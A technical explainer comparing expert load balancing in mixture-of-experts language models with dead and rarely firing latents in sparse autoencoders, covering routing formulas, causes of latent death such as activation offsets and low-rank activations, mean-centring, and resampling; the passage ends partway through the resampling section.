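# Load balancing, dead units and overcrowded features in mixture-of-experts models and sparse autoencoders

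## Experts, sparse dictionaries and the unequal use of their units

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The model's layers update these vectors in turn, and the last layer predicts the next token. An ordinary layer uses all its weights in every update. Mixture-of-experts models and sparse autoencoders instead have many units but use only a few of them for each token.

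A mixture-of-experts layer is part of a language model. It replaces one large network with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token to a handful of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler model that researchers train to describe a language model's activation vectors. It rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Here, "unit" means either an expert or a latent when a statement applies to both.

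Without intervention, these units are used very unevenly, with some active on a large share of all tokens and others on none. Engineers consider idle units wasteful and have devised extra loss terms, quotas and restarts to spread the work. Researchers who want to understand networks would like each unit to represent one concept, meaning a property of the input such as "closing bracket in LaTeX". Balancing matters to them too, because a rule about how often a unit is active may well change which inputs activate it.

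### The mixture-of-experts layer

The experts are feed-forward networks: each multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result back to the original length. Beside them sits a router, usually a single matrix with one row $w_i$ for each of the $N$ experts. For a token with vector $x$ the router computes a score per expert, and the layer keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ highest:

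$$s_i = w_i \cdot x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

The middle formula (a softmax) turns the $k$ surviving scores into positive weights that add up to one. The last formula multiplies the outputs $E_i(x)$ of the chosen experts by those weights and adds up the results. The computer never evaluates the other $N-k$ experts, which saves computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built such layers with up to thousands of experts, adding random noise to the scores before the selection. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, instead write the softmax over all $N$ experts before the selection, so the $k$ weights add up to less than one.

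The Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models have 128 experts per layer, with 8 active per token (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). DeepSeek's V4-Pro is larger, with 384 routed experts per layer, of which 6 process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active at a time. The weights on the chosen experts can be fairly even. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average weights of 0.231 for the top-ranked expert and 0.074 for the eighth in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smaller of the two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models.

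An expert's load is the share of tokens that the router sends to it. If the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, equal use would give each expert a load of one token in 16.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Researchers train SAEs because a network's individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it represents several unrelated concepts rather than just one, as a monosemantic neuron would.

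A likely cause is superposition, the storage of more concepts than a vector has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five concepts of differing importance in vectors of length two. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one concept picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour whenever the neighbour is present. This interference does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Long vectors have far more room because, although a space of $n$ dimensions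 holds only $n$ directions at right angles, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

If concepts are directions and few are present at once, a suitable dictionary should recover them. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The encoder computes one number per latent, and the sparsifying step $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the remaining latents, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. The dictionary has many more latents than the vector has dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

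Three sparsifying steps are common.

- **ReLU with a penalty.** ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the loss gains a term proportional to the sum of all activations. The penalty keeps most latents off, but it also shrinks the activations of latents that ought to be on.
- **TopK.** The SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. Gao and colleagues adopted it partly because it needs no penalty.
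- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass unchanged, while the loss charges for the number of active latents.

JumpReLU uses a threshold because an encoder's value for an absent concept is usually low but not always negative. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that plain ReLU lets these small false positives through, and that lowering the bias to remove them makes the SAE underestimate the true signals too. The number of active latents can vary from token to token with JumpReLU but is fixed with TopK, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

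Monosemantic units let people monitor or change one thing at a time. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of TopK SAEs for the Qwen models, includes an example in which a model with an English prompt had begun to mix Chinese into its answer. The Qwen team ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. If that latent had also represented a concept from arithmetic, suppressing it would have disturbed the arithmetic too.

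### One table for both systems

The output of a mixture-of-experts layer and the reconstruction of an SAE are both weighted sums over a few units, so the same kind of table can describe both. The table has a row for each token in a batch and a column for each unit, with a mark wherever a token uses a unit. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsifying as the problem of allocating a limited number of marks, and compares it to expert routing.

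The numbers below are invented for an example with four tokens, six units and $k=3$. For a router they would be the scores $s_i$, and for an SAE they would be the encoder's values before the sparsifying step. Bold marks the three highest values in each row.

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Marks in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
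| river | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| flooded | **0.7** | **0.9** | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Seoul | **0.6** | **0.8** | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Marks in column | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

TopK and ordinary routing fix the number of marks in every row but not in every column, so units 1 and 2 are active on every token while units 5 and 6 are active on none. Unit 6 came close on "Seoul", where it scored 0.5 and 0.6 would have tied for a place.

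Now keep the budget of twelve marks but fix the columns, giving each unit its two best tokens.

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Marks in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| river | **0.8** | 0.6 | **0.7** | **0.4** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| flooded | 0.7 | **0.9** | **0.6** | 0.2 | **0.5** | **0.4** | 4 |
| Seoul | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.3 | **0.7** | **0.4** | **0.5** | 4 |
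| Marks in column | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

No unit is idle any more, but five of the twelve marks have moved to pairs with lower scores, so the total over all marked pairs has fallen from 8.5 to 7.6. The word "the" has lost two of its three units. Units 5 and 6 are now marked for the same two tokens, so equal use has not given them different roles.

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE applies this kind of column rule to latents, and expert-choice routing applies it to experts. Most methods for balancing experts are gentler. With a load-balancing loss, for instance, each row still has $k$ marks, but a penalty that is lowest when the column totals are equal gradually shifts the scores during training. ReLU and JumpReLU fix neither the row totals nor the column totals.

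### How use becomes unequal

An empty column in one batch would be harmless if the next batch filled it. Training works against that. It changes each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss responds to that weight, and for a unit without a mark the gradient is zero. For the weights $\theta_i$ of an expert and the direction $d_i$ of a latent, the gradients from one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = g_i \left(\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

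Each contains the unit's own weight on that token, $g_i$ or $f_i$, as a factor. In the row-wise table, units 5 and 6 therefore learn nothing from the batch, while units 1 and 2 learn from all four tokens. Units 1 and 2 then fit the data better, their scores tend to rise, and they are selected more often in the next batch. A small advantage at random initialization can be enough to start this cycle.

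Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to settle on large weights for the same few experts every time. They called the imbalance self-reinforcing, since the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more. Ayonrinde describes the same cycle in latents. A rarely active latent receives fewer updates, becomes less useful and fires still less, until it is dead, meaning it no longer fires at all over some long stretch of text.

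Besides feedback, units are used unequally because some concepts are more common than others. Commas outnumber chemical formulas in almost any collection of text, so a unit that represents chemical formulas should have a low column total. The total cannot show whether a unit is rarely used because it fell behind early in training or because its concept is rare, so a rule based only on column totals treats both cases the same.

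### Where experts and latents differ

Experts and latents also differ in ways the table doesn't show, including size. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists a vector length of 2,048 and an expert width of 768 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert has three matrices of that shape, or about 4.7 million weights. A latent for the same vectors has one encoder row and one decoder direction, which together have 4,096 weights, plus a bias. An expert is therefore more than a thousand times larger. It can also do different things with different inputs, while a latent can only write the same direction more or less strongly. Lasy and colleagues argue that a single expert may apply several separate transformations, depending on the kind of text. Two concepts may therefore be able to share an expert without much trouble, but if they share a latent, its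 activation doesn't show which one is present.

Experts and latents also differ in the share of tokens each would handle if all were used equally. For the same Qwen3 model, the wide SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have 128K latents, of which 100 are active per token. With equal use, each latent would be active on about one token in 1,300, and each expert on one in 16. A few thousand tokens are therefore enough to show that an expert is idle, but they are very little evidence that a latent is.

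Idle experts also waste hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors and send tokens back and forth between them. If one expert receives too many tokens, its processor runs short of memory or delays the others, and the processors that hold little-used experts sit partly idle. An unused latent in a sparse autoencoder takes up memory and some computation but doesn't delay the rest of the model. Developers of mixture-of-experts models therefore have a hardware reason to equalize use, independent of what the experts represent.

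The most important difference for interpretation is that experts are part of the model, while an SAE is a tool for studying one. Balancing the experts therefore changes the language model and its predictions, while balancing the latents changes only the SAE's description of the model. That description is imperfect. When Gao and colleagues fed the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 in place of the real vectors, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Zhuo and colleagues combined the two systems, training SAEs with about a million latents each on the outputs of mixture-of-experts layers to find out what the experts contribute.

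### From use to meaning

Sparse use is not enough to make units monosemantic, as a small counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and the text contains four equally common concepts A, B, C and D that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Mixing two concepts therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues add that the squared error used to train SAEs need not reward such mixing, so the example applies more directly to experts than to latents.

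Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, as Lasy and colleagues point out, so several categories must share each expert. Balancing the load does not determine which categories are grouped together. Li (2026) notes in the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that low variation in load helps the hardware but does not necessarily indicate useful specialization. A rule that regulates how often each unit is used may revive a unit that fell out of use early in training, so that it can represent a concept of its own. It may equally make a unit for a rare concept respond to unrelated tokens as well, or spread a common concept over several units.

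## Why some dictionary latents never fire

A latent is dead if it has not fired on any token in a stated window of text. Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens, as did *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). By this measure, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent this. They also mention an SAE from Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

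### Dead, rare, dying and unused latents

The length of the window matters because a working latent can be silent by chance. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, the probability that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent for a concept that occurs on average once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing over 100,000 tokens, a 37% chance over a million, and a chance of less than one in 20,000 over 10 million. These figures assume that occurrences are independent. In real text, a concept often appears many times in one document and is then absent from thousands of others, so not firing is weaker evidence that a latent is dead than the figures imply.

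Larger dictionaries need longer windows for identifying dead latents. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) count a latent as dead if it is silent on 100,000 held-out examples, because death rates in their experiments levelled off by about that number. Their usual dictionary has 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, so with equal use each would fire on one token in 128. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with 100 active, the average would be one token in 160,000. More than half of those latents would be silent over 100,000 tokens even if all were equally active.

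A rare latent seldom fires because its concept is rare, but training can still improve it each time it fires. A latent may also be inactive only on the test data, as a latent for Korean would be on English text. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAEs for medical search, reduces the risk of mistaking such a latent for a dead one by counting a latent as dead only if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries.

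A dying latent still fires occasionally, but training is making it fire less often. Bricken and colleagues found that most latents in their widest SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. In a replication, Neel Nanda noticed that these latents had nearly identical encoder directions but random-looking decoder directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) tentatively suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one fires, the sparsity penalty pushes its weights down, until almost all the remaining weight is on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text. Those neurons supply a nearly constant input, so a weight of the opposite sign acts like a negative bias and keeps the latent off.

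During training, a rare latent's firing frequency should settle near that of its concept, while a dying latent's keeps falling. This decline slows as the latent fires less often, because its weights change only when it fires. Some dying latents will therefore still be firing when training ends.

The number of latents allowed to fire at once, $k$, also affects how many are dead. For dictionaries of 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings, *Explanations that Transfer* reports that 29% are dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$. A share of dead latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the window, the data and $k$.

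### How death sustains itself

The previous section showed that an inactive latent's decoder direction receives no gradient. The same is true of its encoder, which decides whether it fires. In many SAEs the encoder first subtracts a shared bias $b$, which the decoder adds back at the end. Before the sparsifying step, latent $i$ then has the value

$$z_i = w_i\cdot(x-b) + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is its encoder row and $b_i$ its own bias. This value is called the pre-activation. The gradient of the reconstruction error on the encoder row is

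$$\frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,\bigl(d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\bigr)\,(x-b) & \text{if latent } i \text{ fires}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The term $d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$ measures how well the latent's direction matches the error that the other latents have left. A dead latent's weights don't update even if its direction is exactly what the reconstruction lacks. It can fire again only if something outside it changes, such as the shared bias $b$ shifting or, in a TopK SAE, competing latents activating less strongly.

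The optimizer can also make a latent that rarely fires stop firing altogether. Most SAE training uses Adam, which moves each weight by a running average of its gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. After several thousand steps without firing, both averages are near zero. If the latent then fires once, the gradient moves the weight about three times as far, with the usual settings, as it would in a steady series of equal gradients. The weight also keeps moving for about ten steps after the latent stops firing. Simon and colleagues describe how such a large update can make a latent that has just started firing again stop. Wang and colleagues therefore adopted SparseAdam, a variant that updates only the weights whose gradient is not zero.

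### Death before training begins

Missing gradients explain why dead latents stay dead, but not why SAEs trained on some models have many more of them than SAEs trained on others. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on language, vision, protein and DNA models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The share also varied within a single model, from over 80% in early layers of ESM3, a protein language model, to under 20% in later ones.

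In the layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation vectors were large and almost the same on every token. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of $+0.01$ on the large entry gets a constant $+10$ from it and fires on every token, while a latent with a weight of $-0.01$ gets $-10$ and never fires. Only latents with almost no weight on that entry respond to the content of the input.

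The general version splits the pre-activation into two parts. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. At the start of training the biases are zero, so

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the input. Their relative size depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

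where $\sigma$ now stands for the vector of standard deviations of the entries of $x$, and no longer for the sparsifying step.

We can use this ratio to calculate how many latents are dead before training. Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, so its dot product with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, and the signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens.

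A latent is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every token. If its shift is $-t$, it needs at least one token whose signal exceeds $t$. Among $N$ tokens, the expected number of such tokens is

$$N\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt{d}}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. Simon and colleagues set the limit of survival where this number equals one, which gives $t = C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ with $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. The share of latents whose shift is lower than $-t$ is then

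$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions has cancelled out, so the formula applies equally to models with short and long vectors.

In a TopK SAE a latent also has to rank among the $k$ highest of $n$ on some token, and it is dead by TopK if it never does. When $\gamma$ is large, the signals are too small to change the order that the shifts create, and almost the same $k$ latents win every time. The bar is then roughly constant. It lies at the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed, which is $t_k\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ with $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. Putting this bar in place of zero in the argument above gives

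$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $\gamma=10$, $C=4.26$, $k=64$ and $n=8192$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.426 and $t_k$ is 2.42. The share of latents dead by ReLU is $\Phi(-0.426)$, or about 34%, and the share dead by TopK is $\Phi(1.99)$, or about 98%. The 98% includes the 34%, since a latent that is never positive cannot be among the top $k$ either. Only about 190 of the 8,192 latents can fire. The same formulas give the following shares for other values of $\gamma$.

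| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

ReLU causes at most half of the latents to die, however large $\gamma$ becomes, because half of all random directions have a positive shift. With TopK, the dead fraction approaches $1-k/n$ as $\gamma$ grows, which is 99.2% here.

The length of the window matters much less here than for rare latents. At $\gamma=10$, extending it from 10,000 to a million tokens lowers the share of latents dead by ReLU only from about 35% to 32%. If the number of dead latents barely falls as the window grows, a constant offset is a more likely cause than rare concepts.

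To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues first generated artificial activations with chosen values of $\gamma$. The number of dead latents always rose with $\gamma$. They then measured 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This is strong support for formulas with no fitted parameters, although the 454 combinations are not independent tests because they come from only 19 models.

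Tokens with unusually long vectors inflate $\sigma$ and hide the offset, so $\gamma$ was computed after rescaling every token to a common length. Without that step, the correlation across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B was $-0.61$. The formula also predicts too many dead latents where the signal has occasional extreme values, because these make some latents with a very negative shift fire. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal in 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution.

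### Fast and slow recovery

Training could in principle undo the offset by moving the shared bias $b$ to $\mu$. On artificial data with low $\gamma$, this took a few hundred thousand steps, but with $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

Simon and colleagues studied the two causes of dead latents separately at $\gamma=20$. Latents that were dead by TopK mostly recovered within about 200,000 steps. The latents that fire on every token first grow until together they reproduce $\mu$. Their activations then shrink, so other latents need smaller activations for TopK to select them. Freezing $b$ hardly changed this recovery. Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered only when $b$ was free to move. They did so slowly, over the remaining 1.8 million steps, and not all of them recovered.

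The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient on an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so a large average vector $\mu$ makes it larger, while the gradient on the bias has no such factor. The living latents therefore reproduce $\mu$ first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. With everything else frozen, the bias covered 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within about 120,000 steps. When the latents trained alongside it, it had covered only about 87% after a million steps.

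Real models can be worse, because the bias has to move the full length of $\mu$, which $\gamma$ does not measure. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead. But $\mu$ has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents are still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in the ESM3 layer.

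These dynamics also explain why AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to rebuild the remaining error, fails on the worst cases. AuxK also applies ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent with a negative pre-activation, and in the experiments it did not make the bias move any faster. It helps by preventing new deaths. When the living latents shrink and the bar drops, some of them fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. At $\gamma=20$ there was one such death for every two latents that returned from death by TopK, and at $\gamma=30$ the two numbers were about equal. AuxK prevented nearly all of these new deaths up to $\gamma=20$ but not at $\gamma=30$, where most of the latents that were dead by ReLU had been so from the start.

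### Mean-centring

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it before training should prevent them. Simon and colleagues tested this with mean-centring, which sets the shared bias to the average activation at initialization and so removes the shift $w_i\cdot\mu$. Before any training, centring cut the share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training in an ordinary SAE and about 25% in one with AuxK, while the share in the centred SAE stayed near zero. Centring made little difference on GPT-2, where $\gamma$ is low. The intervention is better evidence for this account than the correlations are, because it changes the supposed cause and leaves the rest of the SAE as it was.

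The centred SAEs also found more concepts. For ESM3, the researchers counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database at least one latent could detect with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Latents in dictionary | Concepts found, uncentred | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
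| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents found 100 concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large found 73. If about three quarters of the larger dictionary was dead, as in the run described above, the two had similar numbers of living latents. In that case, the offset would have both reduced the number of living latents and damaged those that remained. The match is only approximate because the concept test used SAEs with 16 active latents, while the earlier run used 64.

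Artificial data allow a more direct check, because the true directions are known. For each true direction, the researchers measured the cosine similarity to the closest latent. The average was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

They also scored how monosemantic each latent was, using a separate model to measure the similarity between its most strongly activating inputs. On ESM3, the centred SAE had about twice as many latents scoring above 0.5 as the uncentred one. It had roughly 5,000 latents scoring above zero, compared with about 1,500 in the uncentred one. By these figures, centring produced more clean latents, but they made up a smaller share of the latents scoring above zero.

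The choice of centre can affect how many latents start out dead. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely long vectors pull the ordinary average away from the typical token. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the ordinary average raised the initial share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced the share to zero.

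Simon and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already used mean-centring, but without showing when it is necessary. Since Gao and colleagues used it and still found 90% of latents dead, an offset probably does not explain those dead latents. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model in their collection, but with a dictionary of only 8,192 latents. Other causes probably matter more in very large dictionaries for language models.

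### Activations that fill only a few directions

Centring still left most latents dead in the SAE for Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. It lowered the initial share of dead latents from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, but 99% of their variance lies along just 4 directions. A latent whose encoder row points mostly in other directions has a pre-activation that hardly varies, so it rarely outranks latents aligned with those 4. Some latents with moderate variance also die, because they rise and fall together with a stronger latent and peak only when it does. All of these latents are dead by TopK rather than by ReLU, since centring removed the offset.

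Wang and colleagues had already connected dead latents with activations of this kind, which are called low-rank. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the variation is spread. If $p_j$ is the $j$-th singular value of the centred data divided by the sum of all singular values, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Bigr)$$

With $m$ equal values, the effective rank is exactly $m$. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer updates, and the attention output is the part of the update that brings in information from other tokens. In several language models, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for residual streams. The shares of dead latents below are for SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, measured over a window of 10 million tokens.

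| Vectors | L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 32 | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Attention output | 128 | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| Residual stream | 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| Residual stream | 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Attention outputs have more dead latents in every column, but effective rank is not the only factor. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), yet with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 46% of the latents were dead for layer 15 and only 0.3% for layer 23. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between effective rank and dead latents but leave the causal mechanism open. The experiments on Evo1 give stronger evidence about the cause, because Simon and colleagues directly changed how the variance was spread across directions. As they made it more even, the number of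 dead latents fell steadily and reached zero well before all directions had equal variance.

Whitening makes the variance fully equal in all directions. It rotates the centred data so that the entries become uncorrelated, then divides each entry by its standard deviation. This removed all initial deaths in every model that Simon and colleagues examined, but it also changes what the SAE has to reconstruct. A direction that had a thousand times more variance than another now counts the same in the error, and the SAE must use as many latents for the lower-variance direction if it is equally complex. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening only where the effective rank is below about 2% of the vector length, and centring alone elsewhere. They compute effective rank from variances, which gives lower numbers than the method of Wang and colleagues, which uses singular values.

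Wang and colleagues propose active-subspace initialization, which changes only the starting weights. It projects the random decoder directions onto the subspace where the data varies most, which by default has 768 of the 4,096 dimensions. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and 50 active, this reduced dead latents from about 16,100 to 4, compared with 55 for AuxK. In a dictionary of a million latents, combining the method with SparseAdam reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%.

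The method does not suit Evo1. The default of 768 directions still includes the few dominant ones, so the same latents keep being selected. Simon and colleagues got few dead latents only when they kept one or two directions, which makes the whole dictionary start out on a line or in a plane.

### When a dead latent is a loss

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that language models have more concepts than any SAE has latents, which would rule out a shortage of concepts as the reason some latents never fire. The benchmark's artificial data follows the same assumption, with 16,384 known concepts for SAEs of 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves, matched the true concepts best overall but did worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents.

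A dictionary can still be too large for its training data, because each token trains only the latents that fire on it. Wang and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens with 50 latents active per token. In a dictionary of a million latents, each therefore fires 40,000 times on average, and latents for rare concepts fire far less often. Gao and colleagues found that, for dictionaries trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grows with the number of latents to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times larger therefore converges on less than half as many tokens per latent. They note that this trend must eventually stop, since the training signal per latent would otherwise approach zero.

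Researchers can estimate how much dead latents worsen reconstruction by reviving them. Wang and colleagues found that, with an L0 of 40, 62% of the latents were dead in the plain SAE, and active-subspace initialization, which left almost none dead, reduced the reconstruction error by 7%. With an L0 of 80, 19% were dead in the plain SAE, and the error fell by less than 2%. At the largest dictionary sizes, AuxK left fewer latents dead than active-subspace initialization without SparseAdam, but its error was higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents revived by AuxK contributed little to the reconstruction. Those latents may still be useful, because a latent that barely reduces the average error can represent a rare concept that someone wants to find.

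Whether an offset kills a latent depends on the angle between the latent's random starting direction and $\mu$, not on whether there is a concept for it to learn. Even so, having fewer dead latents does not prove that a dictionary is better. When Simon and colleagues normalized and rescaled each ESM3 vector instead of centring the data, the share of dead latents fell from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE found fewer biological concepts than before. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, their centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents only because more than 640 latents fired on each token, ten times the intended number.

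## Reviving dead latents by resampling and auxiliary losses

Mean-centring and better starting weights reduce the number of latents that die, but they don't help a latent that has already stopped firing and so receives no gradient. Engineers try to revive such a latent either by overwriting its weights, which is called resampling, or by adding a loss term that gives it a gradient. The latent also needs something to learn, usually whatever the rest of the dictionary reconstructs badly.

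### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues resampled at four points in training, 25,000 steps apart. Each time, they took these steps:

1. List the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a large random sample of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Replace the latent's decoder direction with that input, scaled to length one.
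5. Point its encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for the weights that changed.

Squaring the loss favours the inputs that the SAE handles worst. If 1% of the inputs have three times the loss of the others, they supply about 8% of the new directions. The Adam reset probably matters least, because Adam's moving averages for a dead latent are already near zero after so many steps without firing.

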